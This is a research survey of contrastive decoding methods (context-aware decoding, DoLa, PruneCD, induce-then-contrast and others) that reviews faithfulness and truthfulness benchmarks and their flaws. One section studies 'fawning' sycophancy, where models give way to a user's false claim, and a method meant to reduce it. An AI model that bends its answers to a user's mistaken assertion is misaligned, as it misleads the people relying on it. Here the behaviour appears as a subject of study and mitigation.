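Contrasts between models of different sizes or training stages compare two probability distributions over the same text. The KL formula still applies, since it works for any two distributions as long as the second gives nonzero probability to everything the first allows. Suppose an auditor has a text that a model wrote either before or after a stretch of training, and doesn't know which. The later model's log-probability minus the earlier model's, summed over all the tokens, is the log of the factor by which the auditor should multiply the odds that the later model wrote the text. Amplifying this difference therefore produces text characteristic of the later model. Such text may reveal a harmful behaviour that the training caused, but it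 may equally reveal a change in style, such as more frequent bullet points.

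## Benchmark studies with a supplied document

Researchers can test whether contrast makes a model rely more on evidence by giving it a text and marking its output against that text. They have done this with news summaries, reading-comprehension questions and tables of data. In these benchmarks, "correct" means faithful to the text, so an answer can be true of the world and still lose marks. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient's record that lists the diagnosis as pneumonia and the treatment as "antibiotics". A summary that says the patient received amoxicillin is unfaithful because the record doesn't specify a drug, even though amoxicillin is a common prescription for pneumonia.

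### Contrast only where the model is uncertain

In 2022, van der Poel and colleagues tested conditional PMI decoding, their method of applying PMI only where the model's entropy passes a threshold. It scores tokens by the first line here below the threshold, and by the second above it:

score = log p(y | article)

score = log p(y | article) − w × log p(y)

A separate model estimates p(y), the marginal probability. The weight w differs slightly from the α of the general formula because the intact run keeps a weight of one, but at any single step it gives the same token ranking as α = w / (1 − w).

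The evidence for this trigger came from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. For 500 of the test articles, annotators had marked the words in the published summary that the article did not support. The researchers ran two models over these summaries: a network trained only on XSum, and the stronger BART, which had general pre-training first. For the weaker model, entropy averaged 4.20 at the first token of a hallucinated passage and 3.69 at supported tokens. For BART the averages were 3.12 and 2.39. (An appendix table attaches these figures to the opposite models, but the weaker model also gives the summaries lower probabilities, which fits the main text.)

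However, people wrote these summaries, so the figures describe where a journalist added outside information, not where the models made errors. The difference is also too small to trigger contrast reliably. The best threshold was about 3.6 for both models, which is below both of the weaker model's averages and above both of BART's. The method therefore probably applied contrast to many supported tokens in the weaker model and failed to apply it to many hallucinated ones in BART.

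The effect on generated summaries was slight, and the two automatic measures of faithfulness moved in opposite directions. FACTScore rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for the weaker model and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART, while FactCC fell from 0.221 to 0.193 and from 0.232 to 0.227, respectively. The researchers preferred FACTScore because its classifier was trained for XSum, whereas FactCC's was trained on other news articles. That is a fair reason, but no human judges checked the new summaries, and BART's rise of 0.002 on FACTScore is very little to set against its fall on FactCC.

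The researchers also rescored the 500 annotated summaries to see which tokens the method penalised. In the weaker model, it lowered the average log-probability of hallucinated tokens by 0.50 and that of supported tokens by 0.35. In BART, it lowered both by 0.07, so on average it did not distinguish between them. Only the first token of each hallucinated passage received a larger penalty, of 0.13. This result is biased in the method's favour, because the researchers had chosen the weight and threshold partly to lower the scores of those first tokens in the same summaries.

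One of their examples shows what can go wrong. The article reports the trial of a driver who struck and killed a man on a motorbike. The weaker model's ordinary summary says only that a driver went to jail for causing a man's death by careless driving. With contrast, the summary says that the driver hit a car and killed a couple. The subtraction made the summary more specific but no more faithful to the article.

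### Context-aware decoding

Shi and colleagues introduced CAD the following year. It applies contrast at every token, with no such trigger. They tested it on eight models, two sizes each from the OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 families.

The summarization tests used α = 0.5 and two news collections, XSum and CNN-DM. All eight models improved on every measure. For the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN-DM and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. The gains were much smaller for FLAN-T5, the only one of the four model families trained to follow instructions. Its larger model went from 90.4 to 93.1 on CNN-DM. In one example, the article was an obituary of the Irish actor Mick Lally. The summary from ordinary decoding began with "Westminister actor Pat Lally", while the CAD summary named *Glenroe* and *Ballykissangel*,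 two series that the article mentions.

In the other tests, the supplied text conflicted with what the model had learned, and α was set to 1. MemoTrap requires a familiar saying to be completed with an unfamiliar ending. One prompt contains an instruction to write a quote ending in the word "early", followed by "Better late than". Ordinary decoding produced "never" and CAD produced "early". The instruction serves as the document, and the copy receives only the beginning of the saying. With CAD, LLaMA-30B's score rose from 25.8 to 50.6 per cent. MemoTrap is a clean test of whether a model uses its instructions, but not of truthfulness, because neither ending is true or false.

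On NQ-Swap, the set of questions whose documents contain a substituted answer, CAD raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent. On the original questions with unaltered documents, it raised the score from 23.8 to 34.0 per cent. The larger FLAN-T5 also gained on the altered documents but fell from 85.5 to 82.5 per cent on the originals. Shi and colleagues point out that FLAN-T5 had seen this dataset in training. Its copy could therefore give many right answers a high probability without the document, and CAD would then lower those answers' scores.

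### Rewarding agreement with a false text

When a document is accurate, an answer copied from it looks the same as one remembered from training. NQ-Swap distinguishes them by replacing the answer in the document, but this makes the answer key false. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an altered passage in which most of Ireland leaves the United Kingdom in 1971. Asked when Ireland gained independence from England, Qwen3-8B answered "1922", which the benchmark marks as wrong. With CAD, it answered "1971" and received full marks.

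The field's vocabulary can hide the difference between following a document and being truthful. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models to prefer answers that follow altered documents. One of their passages describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and gives the president of the United States as Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician. When asked for the head of state of Moore's country, a "faithful" model answers Komšić. They call the factual answer, Charles III, "stubborn". This training suits a company that wants a chatbot to follow its latest price list, but it is poorly suited to a fact-checker.

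Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, scored the opposite behaviour. They first asked each model three versions of each question without a document, and kept the facts that it got right every time or wrong every time. They then supplied accurate or corrupted passages, which gave 400 cases where only the passage was right, 400 where only the model was right, and 400 where both were right.

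Even greedy decoding, which uses no contrast, gave the true answer in only about 1 to 5 per cent of cases with a corrupted passage, across four models. CAD lowered this to under 1 per cent. When asked for the capital of France with a passage that named Lyon, all four models answered "Lyon" under both methods. With no passage, they answered "Paris".

A little algebra shows why CAD can't help here. Take the log-odds of the true answer against the false one, which are positive when the model favours the truth. Under the general formula,

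log-odds after contrast = log-odds with document + α × (log-odds with document − log-odds without)

If a false document has already switched the model from the true answer to the false one, the first term and the bracket are both negative, so every value of α makes the error worse. If an accurate document has already corrected the model, both are positive and contrast isn't needed. CAD changes which of the two answers scores higher only when the document has shifted the odds substantially without reversing them, as in the World Cup example. In that case, CAD helps if the document is right and does harm if it is wrong.

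CAD also did badly where the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, which is more surprising because CAD was designed for this situation. Greedy decoding scored between 59.5 and 91.3 per cent on these cases, and CAD between 21.8 and 70.5. Many of the failures had little to do with knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B shortened answers, so that "Greenland shark" became "Greenland". Llama-3-8B gave the right answer but then went on copying from the passage, so its output was not an exact match. Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores or scraps of website boilerplate. A plausibility constraint should exclude such improbable tokens, but the CAD formula that Jiang and colleagues give, like the original, has none.

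One proposed remedy compares the model's confidence at each token with and without the document, and moves back towards the model's memory when the run without the document is more confident. This raised the score on corrupted passages to between 15.8 and 33.3 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the model still follows a false document in most cases where its memory was correct.

### Subtracting the misled run

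The false text may also come from the user. Shangguan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, studied how models give way to a mistaken claim in a prompt, which is usually called sycophancy. If CAD treated such a claim as its document, the model would agree with the claim even more. Shangguan and colleagues instead had the model rewrite the user's prompt in neutral terms, then subtracted the run with the original, misleading prompt from the run with the neutral one. They used α = 1 and a plausibility constraint of 0.2.

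Most of their tests asked whether a film or business review was positive or negative. Some prompts added a remark such as "I'm pretty sure it's positive" to a negative review. Others asked whether the review was positive "given" one or more details that ChatGPT had invented. The remark reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy on film reviews from 93.3 to 36.0 per cent, well below chance, and the method raised it back to 91.8. The remark lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the method had little to correct.

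The effect of invented details was harder to undo. With three invented details in the prompt, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on Yelp business reviews fell from 97.3 to 57.1 per cent, and the method raised it to 76.7. This test also included the neutral prompt without any subtraction, which reached 75.6. Rewriting the question therefore accounts for about 18.5 points of the recovery, and the subtraction for about one. On film reviews with an invented detail, Llama-3-70B scored slightly lower with the method (85.6 per cent) than without it (87.3).

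They also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and put a false answer before each question. One prompt began with the claim that eating watermelon seeds makes watermelons grow in your stomach. Here the correct answers are the ones that are true in the world, and the results look better. Mistral-7B chose the best answer 52.1 per cent of the time normally, 40.1 per cent with the false claim, and 57.5 per cent with both the false claim and the method. But the test is multiple choice, and the false claim comes from the question's wrong answers. Subtracting a run that has just read a wrong answer lowers that answer's score in particular, so the false claim may have given the method a hint.

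Subtracting in this direction is safe only if the user is wrong. Suppose a review is positive, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 with a neutral prompt and 0.95 when the user says the review is positive. Contrast at α = 1 lowers the probability to 0.22, and the model contradicts a user who was right. CAD uses the same formula, and in both methods a person has to decide beforehand which of the two runs to trust.

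### Trained methods and current models

The original CAD results came from models that often ignored the supplied document. LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer less than a tenth of the time on NQ-Swap, which left much room for improvement. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues repeated the test on six newer models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They chose the contrast strength using a separate set of questions.

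| Study | Model | Original documents, plain → CAD | Altered documents, plain → CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | LLaMA-30B | 23.8 → 34.0 | 9.6 → 37.7 |
| Shi and colleagues | FLAN-T5 11B | 85.5 → 82.5 | 73.0 → 77.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | Average of six models | 76.0 → 72.5 | 56.9 → 62.4 |

The studies score answers differently (Lee and colleagues give credit for partial matches), but the newer models behave more like FLAN-T5 than like LLaMA. Across all tasks in the 2026 study, CAD raised scores by 7.8 points on altered documents and lowered them by 2.1 on ordinary ones. On two other models, OLMo-2-13B and Yi-1.5-9B, it lowered the combined score by 8.5 and 3.7 points, respectively.

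On ordinary documents, CAD turned about 12 per cent of the six models' correct answers into errors. It did more damage where the model gave the answer a higher probability without the passage, as the theory of PMI predicts. In one passage, the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team has the two longest winning streaks, the longer being 111 games. When asked how many games in a row the team had won, Qwen3-8B answered "111" normally and "two" with CAD. Both answers appear in the passage, so a method that only rewards dependence on the passage won't necessarily favour the right one.

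Lee and colleagues found that a crude check prevents most of this harm. They keep the ordinary answer if its words occur in the passage, and otherwise try up to two replacements made with contrast. This raised scores by 12.5 points on altered documents and 2.3 on ordinary ones. They also tried using PMI to decide which answers CAD should replace, choosing those whose probability the passage had raised least. In a test limited to free-form questions, this lowered scores on ordinary documents by 0.8 points, while the word check raised them by 1.3. NQ-Swap is unusually favorable to the word check because the alteration removes the original answer from the passage, so a remembered answer nearly always fails. The word check doesn't have that advantage on ordinary documents, but it still outperformed PMI there.

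Duong and colleagues found that their training method, SCOPE, was more effective than either conditional PMI decoding or CAD on models they had already fine-tuned for each task. SCOPE applies the contrast during training instead of decoding. It generates deliberately flawed texts by taking most tokens from a model that sees the source and the rest from one that does not, then trains the fine-tuned model to prefer the reference texts to the flawed ones.

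On four datasets that turn tables or other structured data into sentences, the decoding methods made almost no difference. For Llama-2-7B on ToTTo, which uses tables from Wikipedia, the automatic faithfulness score was 46.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, 46.3 with CAD, 46.4 with PMI decoding and 51.9 with SCOPE. GPT-4, as judge, rated the outputs of CAD and the fine-tuned model equally faithful in 93 per cent of cases. The decoding methods probably had little effect because a fine-tuned model can guess little about an unfamiliar table, so subtracting the copy's predictions changes little.

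The decoding methods had more room to improve faithfulness in summaries. On medical articles, the faithfulness score rose from 46.9 to 48.0 with PMI decoding, 52.7 with CAD and 58.2 with SCOPE. On XSum, CAD gained only 1.3 points and SCOPE gained 8.9, although SCOPE's summaries also shared much less wording with the published ones. Human annotators compared SCOPE with ordinary fine-tuning on 125 descriptions of tables, and judged SCOPE more faithful in 40 per cent of cases and less faithful in 15 per cent.

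CAD did better in a test on Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning for each task. Chen, Wang and Hu (2026) found in *SFAD* that it raised the faithfulness of XSum summaries from 72.9 to 84.3. But it gained at most about two points on three sets of questions that need long answers, and it lowered scores on short questions, from 78.2 to 71.3 per cent on PopQA. It also doubled the running time.

Their alternative steers the large model towards a second model's predictions, whereas CAD steers it away from those of an error-prone copy. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to stick to supplied documents and ran it alongside the large one. When the small model disagrees strongly and is confident, the method makes the tokens favoured by the small model more likely. The method scored 87.4 on XSum and 86.4 on PopQA. It also ran faster than the large model alone, because the small model drafts text for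 the large one to check.

These comparisons come from researchers promoting rival methods, and none includes the largest commercial models, whose providers often withhold the logits needed for contrast. But they agree that CAD still makes summaries more faithful when a model has had no special training for the task, and that it still makes models follow documents that contradict what they have learned. They also agree that current models usually do better without CAD on ordinary questions with a good document.

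Even a perfect score on altered documents would not show whether a model is truthful. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested leading models of the time on questions with altered documents and on a factual version of the same benchmark. With the altered documents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 36 per cent and DeepSeek R1 scored 74. With the factual ones, they scored 72 and 81. The scores on altered documents show that Claude relied less on what it was given, which is a fault if the user wanted it to follow the document but may be a virtue if the user wanted the facts. The scores on factual documents can't show whether a model used the document or its memory, because either could lead to the right answer.

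## Benchmark studies of factual recall without a source

When a model answers from memory, there is no document to withhold from the copy. Most methods instead make the copy by damaging the model, such as by stopping it early, removing parts of it or training it on falsehoods. The benchmarks test whether answers are factually correct. Contrasting the model with its copy can only bring out knowledge the model already has. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa, their layer-contrast method, cannot correct misinformation a model picked up in training.

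### How DoLa works

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, each of which adds to an internal state, a long list of numbers. The state changes gradually between layers, so applying the output stage early gives a rough version of what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

DoLa takes four steps for every token:

1. Run the model once, and apply the output stage to the last layer and to a set of earlier candidate layers.
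2. Measure how far each early prediction is from the final one, and choose the layer with the largest distance.
3. Apply the plausibility constraint to the final prediction, with β at 0.1.
4. For each remaining token, subtract its log-probability at the chosen layer from its log-probability at the last layer, and apply the softmax function to the results.

The distance in step 2 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two predictions P and Q with average M, it is

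JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Unlike KL divergence, it is the same in both directions, and it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The method chooses the most distant layer because a large change after a layer may mean that the later layers added a fact. When LLaMA-7B named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" kept changing until the last few layers, while its predictions for words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle. Chuang and colleagues checked this on 3,250 passages with labelled names. The most distant prediction came from before any layer had run for 76 per cent of ordinary tokens, compared with 36 per cent of tokens in names. For tokens in names, it usually came from the upper layers.

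The subtraction in step 4 gives the final layer no extra weight. It therefore ranks tokens as the general formula would if α were infinitely large, and only the plausibility constraint excludes absurd tokens.

### The LLaMA results

The main test was the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Each of its 817 questions has several true and several false reference answers, and the model scores each answer by its log-probability. Three measures summarise the scores:

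- MC1 is the share of questions on which the single best answer outscores every false one.
- MC2 turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one for each question, and reports the total for the true answers.
- MC3 is the share of true answers that outscore every false one.

| LLaMA size | MC1, plain → DoLa | MC2, plain → DoLa | MC3, plain → DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 19.2 → 32.1 |
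| 13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 20.8 → 34.8 |
| 33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 24.2 → 34.0 |
| 65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 22.7 → 34.3 |

For models with 13B parameters or more, MC1 hardly changed, while MC2 still rose by 13 to 22 points. Chuang and colleagues describe MC1 as a winner-takes-all measure that is more sensitive to fluctuations. This may partly explain the difference, but MC2 also has the weakness of depending on the scale of the scores.

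Suppose a question has two true answers, scored −10 and −12, and two false ones, scored −10.2 and −10.4. The answer labelled best is the one at −12, so the model fails on MC1. Its MC2 is 43 per cent. Multiplying every score by ten keeps the ranking the same, so the model still fails on MC1, but its MC2 rises to 87 per cent. *CHAIR* (2025), which also ranks answers by a score that is not a log-probability, multiplies that score by 300 before computing MC2 and notes that the factor has no effect on MC1 or MC3.

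DoLa's scores were also on an unusual scale. For this test only, Chuang and colleagues left out the softmax in step 4 because the results were better without it. At 7B, MC2 was 63.8 without the softmax and 52.2 with it, so leaving it out accounts for half of the 23-point gain. MC1 was almost the same either way (32.2 and 31.9). They also gave each token that failed the plausibility constraint a score of −1,000. An answer with one such token therefore gets almost no probability if another answer has none. MC2 is then close to the share of questions on which any true answer ranks first, which is an easier test than MC1.

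Changes in the scale of the scores cannot fully explain the results, because MC3 depends only on how the answers rank and it rose at every model size. DoLa evidently moved some alternative true answers above the false ones without doing the same for the best answer.

Later runs produced smaller gains in MC2. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports MC2 gains of 16, 16 and 11 points at 7B, 13B and 33B, and MC1 gains of 9, 2 and 2 points respectively. *Steering off Course* (2025) recomputed the measures with proper probabilities and found the improvement on LLaMA much smaller than in the original paper, though still substantial.

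*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by TruthfulQA's creators, describes a separate flaw in the benchmark's multiple-choice format that could inflate scores. Models did about equally well on a corrected version, so the flaw probably did not distort past results much.

DoLa raised accuracy by 0.2 to 3.7 points on FACTOR, in which a model picks the correct continuation of a long passage from four options. The method seems to need a fairly capable model. On GPT-2 Medium (335 million parameters), it cut accuracy on FACTOR's news passages from 41.0 to 22.2 per cent, worse than guessing. Chuang and colleagues suggest that a small model contains too little factual knowledge for its layers to differ usefully.

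### Refusals that count as true

TruthfulQA also has a version with written answers, which a trained judge model rates for truth and informativeness. A model that always replies "I have no comment" can score 100 per cent for truth and zero for informativeness. A model's truth score can therefore rise because it has learned to say less.

This happened when Chuang and colleagues tried ordinary contrastive decoding, with LLaMA-7B as the copy. At 33B, the share of answers rated true rose from 62.5 to 81.5 per cent, but refusals rose from 38.1 to 62.7 per cent. If we assume that the judge rated every refusal as true, we can separate the two:

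| LLaMA-33B | Rated true | Refusals | True answers, without refusals | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.5 | 38.1 | 24.4 | 37.5 |
| Contrast with LLaMA-7B | 81.5 | 62.7 | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| DoLa | 56.4 | 8.2 | 48.2 | 43.6 |

The contrast with LLaMA-7B halved the number of false answers, but it also produced fewer true ones. Chuang and colleagues suspect the prompt, which mentions "I have no comment" as a possible reply. The 33B model follows instructions better than the 7B model, so subtracting the smaller model would have exaggerated the larger one's tendency to give that reply. If so, the contrast made the model follow the prompt more closely, and this was scored as truthfulness.

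DoLa had the opposite effect, lowering the truth score but doubling the share of questions that got a true answer. It also produced more false statements, because it gave wrong answers to many questions that the plain model had declined. For example, the plain model had no comment on the effects of red shoes, while DoLa answered that they make it harder to hide. In other cases DoLa corrected a common error. When asked for the date on which the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, the plain model gave July 4, 1776 and DoLa gave August 2.

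DoLa raised the paper's combined score, for answers that are both true and informative, by 12 to 17 points across the four model sizes. The paper's comparison of DoLa with ordinary contrast is less secure, because the scores may not be comparable. The combined score equals the truth score multiplied by the informativeness score in the rows for ordinary contrast, but not in the other rows.

Ordinary contrast also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Subtracting LLaMA-7B's predictions reduced it from 16.7 to 9.1 per cent at 13B, from 33.8 to 28.4 at 33B and from 51.2 to 44.0 at 65B. A 7B model can do some reasoning, and the subtraction penalises that along with its mistakes. DoLa raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points at these sizes and lowered it slightly at 7B.

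### Other ways to damage the model

*PruneCD* measured how flat DoLa's early predictions are, using 1,000 trivia questions and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's final predictions had an average entropy of 1.37, while the early predictions that DoLa used averaged 11.75, close to the 11.76 of a completely flat prediction over Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. On average, the early prediction's top 25 tokens included only 0.43 of the final prediction's top 25. DoLa's selection rule may contribute to this flatness, since a flat prediction is about as far from a confident one as the Jensen–Shannon divergence allows.

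*PruneCD* makes its copy by removing the few layers whose individual removal most reduced MC1 on held-out TruthfulQA questions. In a preliminary test that removed eight middle layers, the copy's entropy was 2.27 and its top 25 tokens included 15.5 of the full model's. With the chosen layers removed from the copy, the share of written TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 37.3 to 79.0 per cent. Most of this gain came from informativeness. The share of informative answers rose from 42.0 to 85.2 per cent, while the share of true answers rose from 88.9 to 92.8 per cent. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the share of true answers fell from 73.4 to 66.5 per cent.

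Gema and colleagues found the retrieval heads that DeCoRe switches off by having the model copy a sentence hidden in a long text and ranking the heads by how often they did the copying. They set α at each token equal to the entropy of the intact model's prediction. The method was designed for questions that come with a document. They found only marginal gains on recall, where the method could help if the same heads carry information from the question to the answer, and concluded that retrieval heads may not play a main part in recalling facts.

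Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested induce-then-contrast decoding in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 questions with false answers and subtracted the fine-tuned model's predictions from those of Llama-2-7B-Chat. This raised MC1 from 37.6 to 46.3 and MC2 from 54.6 to 69.1. Prompting the chat model to make things up and subtracting those predictions instead raised MC1 by only 0.3 points. Training on 1,000 false answers raised it by 1.5 points, and training on 294 real errors by the model raised it by 1.6. Unlike layer contrast, this method brings in outside knowledge, because someone has to supply the false answers.

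Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on biographies, checking each claim separately. It raised the share of correct claims from 63.8 to 66.3 per cent and barely changed how often the model agreed to write a biography. In one case, it corrected the birth year of the Soviet general Vasily Chuikov from 1904 to 1900. Fine-tuning the model on 3,500 accurate biographies instead lowered the share of correct claims to 28.7 per cent, while the share of requests it answered rose from 37.5 to 99.5 per cent. They suggest that this training taught the model to answer whether or not it knew enough.

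The gains from these methods are mostly larger on TruthfulQA than on plainer tests of knowledge:

| Study | Model and copy | TruthfulQA MC1 | Plainer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PruneCD* | Llama-3.1-8B, layers removed | 38.6 → 42.8 | Trivia: 67.0 → 67.5 |
| Gema and colleagues | Llama-3-70B, retrieval heads off | 49.6 → 54.0 | Trivia: 74.8 → 74.8 |
| Gema and colleagues | Llama-3-70B, with Llama-3-8B as copy | 49.6 → 57.8 | Trivia: 74.8 → 72.8 |
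| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, trained on falsehoods | 37.6 → 46.3 | Biographies: 63.8 → 66.3 |

TruthfulQA's wrong answers are popular misconceptions, which a damaged or smaller copy is likely to favor, so subtracting the copy's scores makes the model less likely to choose them. Errors on trivia questions are less predictable, and the copy often favors the right answer too. The third row shows this most clearly: MC1 rose by eight points while the model recalled fewer facts, and its accuracy also fell by about four points on two other sets of factual questions. A high TruthfulQA score is therefore better evidence that a model avoids familiar myths than that it recalls more facts. *PruneCD* has a further advantage on TruthfulQA because it used questions from that benchmark to decide which layers to remove.

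### Damaging the question

*Dynamic PMI-Guided Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) alters the copy's prompt instead of the model itself, and tries three versions. One deletes the question but keeps the surrounding instructions and examples. Another shuffles the question's words, so the copy might receive "France the of What is capital?" The third keeps only the grammatical frame, as in "What is the _ of _?" Each is meant to show what the model would answer if it relied on a shortcut, such as the examples in the prompt, the presence of certain words, or a familiar sentence pattern.

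The shuffled question is an odd baseline because a reader can still guess Paris from the words "France", "What" and "capital". Subtracting the shuffled run therefore penalises the right answer as well as any wrong answer suggested by the same words. Shuffling still gave the best MC1 score, raising Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.1 to 44.1, compared with 41.6 for deleting the question and 42.1 for keeping only the frame.

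An increase in refusals does not explain these results. With shuffled questions, the share of written answers rated true rose from 71.0 to 79.1 per cent, while refusals fell from 11.0 to 4.2 per cent. Human raters who checked 100 questions found the same pattern, with true answers up from 65 to 77 per cent and refusals down from 13 to 5 per cent. The fall in refusals makes this better evidence than a higher truth score alone, though some details in the answers are doubtful. When asked which large country spends the most on international tourism, the plain model answered the United States, and the contrastive versions correctly answered China. But one version gave China's spending as $254 billion in 2020, which is hard to believe for the first year of the pandemic.

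The gains on general knowledge were small. Chen and colleagues used only 200 questions from each benchmark other than TruthfulQA, so the best improvement on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was only three questions, from 67.0 to 68.5 per cent.

### Independent tests

The same model's baseline scores can vary widely between papers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary decoding, *PruneCD* reports an MC1 of 38.6 and a GSM8K accuracy of 77.2 per cent, whereas Chen and colleagues report 36.1 and 48.5. Differences in prompts, samples and scoring can change scores by more than the effects these papers measure, so comparisons in which one team tests several methods under the same conditions are especially useful.

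In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (April 2026), Si, Li and colleagues compared training-free methods on four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested two versions of DoLa, one using the lower half of the layers and one using the upper half. They also tested ROSE, a method related to instruction contrast that subtracts the model's output under a prompt that invites bad behaviour.

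| Model | MC1, plain | MC1, DoLa (lower / upper) | MC1, ROSE | MMLU, plain → ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.7 | 48.7 / 48.7 | 56.1 | 55.6 → 52.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 31.5 | 31.2 / 31.3 | 34.8 | 23.7 → 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.7 | 30.7 / 31.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 → 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.1 | 41.1 / 38.2 | 53.1 | 63.8 → 48.8 |

DoLa's largest gain in MC1 was 0.3 points, and its largest loss was 2.9. MC2, which had risen by as much as 23 points in the original paper, did not rise for any model. On Mistral-7B, both versions of DoLa matched the plain model to three decimal places on TruthfulQA, MMLU and a test of social bias, which suggests that the subtraction hardly changed the model's token scores. DoLa did little harm on the other tests. MMLU scores stayed the same or rose slightly. Llama-3.1-8B's conversation score rose from 7.5 to as much as 8.4 out of 10, while the other three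 models lost up to 0.2 points.

ROSE raised MC1 scores on every model but lowered MMLU scores. Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell almost to 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing among four options. The subtraction may not have caused this drop, because adding a standard safety prompt to the same model, with no contrast, cut its MMLU score to 28.4 per cent and raised MC1 to 36.1. Some of ROSE's effect on truthfulness may therefore also come from its extra text.

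Both methods also took more time. Chuang and colleagues had measured a slowdown of 1 to 8 per cent for DoLa. In the tests by Si and colleagues, Llama-2-7B took about 10.4 seconds per answer with DoLa and 8.6 without it, although the DoLa answers were about a quarter shorter, so each token took roughly 65 per cent longer. ROSE, which needs a second run with a long prompt, took 19.3 seconds per answer.

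Si and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the original ones because the DoLa paper put worked examples before each question and they did not. The choice of model probably matters too. *Steering off Course* found that DoLa's improvements on most measures were not significant for any model outside the original LLaMA family except Pythia, and that Qwen 2 7B and Llama 2 70B got slightly worse on some. Gema and colleagues likewise found that DoLa with the lower layers changed Llama 3's scores on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and three sets of factual questions by less than half a point.

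*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) offers a reason. Researchers developed methods like DoLa on models that initially scored 2 to 33 per cent on TruthfulQA, whereas modern instruction-tuned models start at 55 to 83 per cent. Training a model to be helpful and accurate may already provide most of the improvement that contrast could add. The results for *PruneCD* and dynamic PMI count against this explanation, since both methods produced sizeable gains on an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. But Si and colleagues did not test these two methods, induce-then-contrast or DeCoRe, and the main evidence for the larger gains comes from the methods' own developers.

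## Placebo-controlled experiments on image description

A method can raise a benchmark score for reasons other than the one its developers give. Researchers can test for this with a placebo, as in drug trials. They replace the subtraction in self-contrast with something that has no information about the right answer, such as a fixed bonus for the word "Yes" or random noise, and check whether the score still rises. They have run such controls mainly on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Hallucination here means output that the image does not support.

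### Object hallucination and two ways to measure it

Object hallucination occurs when a model mentions an object that is not in the image. For example, a model shown a laid table might report a fork that isn't there, because forks often appear in descriptions of tables. Most research on the problem relies on two tests.

POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", with 9,000 questions for each of three image collections (COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA). The right answer to half of them is "Yes". Questions about absent objects have three levels of difficulty. "Random" questions name any absent object, "popular" ones name an absent object that is common across the collection, and "adversarial" ones name an absent object that usually appears with something in the picture.

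CHAIR (unrelated to the 2025 paper of that name) tests free description, using a program that checks the objects a model mentions against those that annotators marked in the image. CHAIR-S is the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one absent object, and CHAIR-I is the percentage of all object mentions that are wrong, so lower scores are better. If a description mentions a dog, a ball, a bench and a bicycle, but the image has no bicycle, CHAIR-S counts the whole description as an error, while CHAIR-I counts one wrong mention out of four. The program recognises only 80 kinds of object, so it misses other hallucinations.

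CHAIR-S also depends heavily on the length of the description, because a longer one has more chances to contain an error. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Where It Matters*, measured a CHAIR-S of 25.2 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used open model, with a limit of 64 tokens, and 53.0 per cent with 128. Scores from papers with different limits are therefore not comparable.

### Three methods and their developers' claims

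The controlled experiments concentrate on three methods. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the copy's image, and instruction contrastive decoding gives the copy a misleading role. Self-introspective decoding (2024) interferes with the copy's network. A vision-language model divides an image into patches and represents them as visual tokens. After the first few layers, the copy keeps only the tokens that have received the least attention. In the version Chen and colleagues ran for their *CONCOR* benchmark, the copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 100 of its 576 visual tokens.

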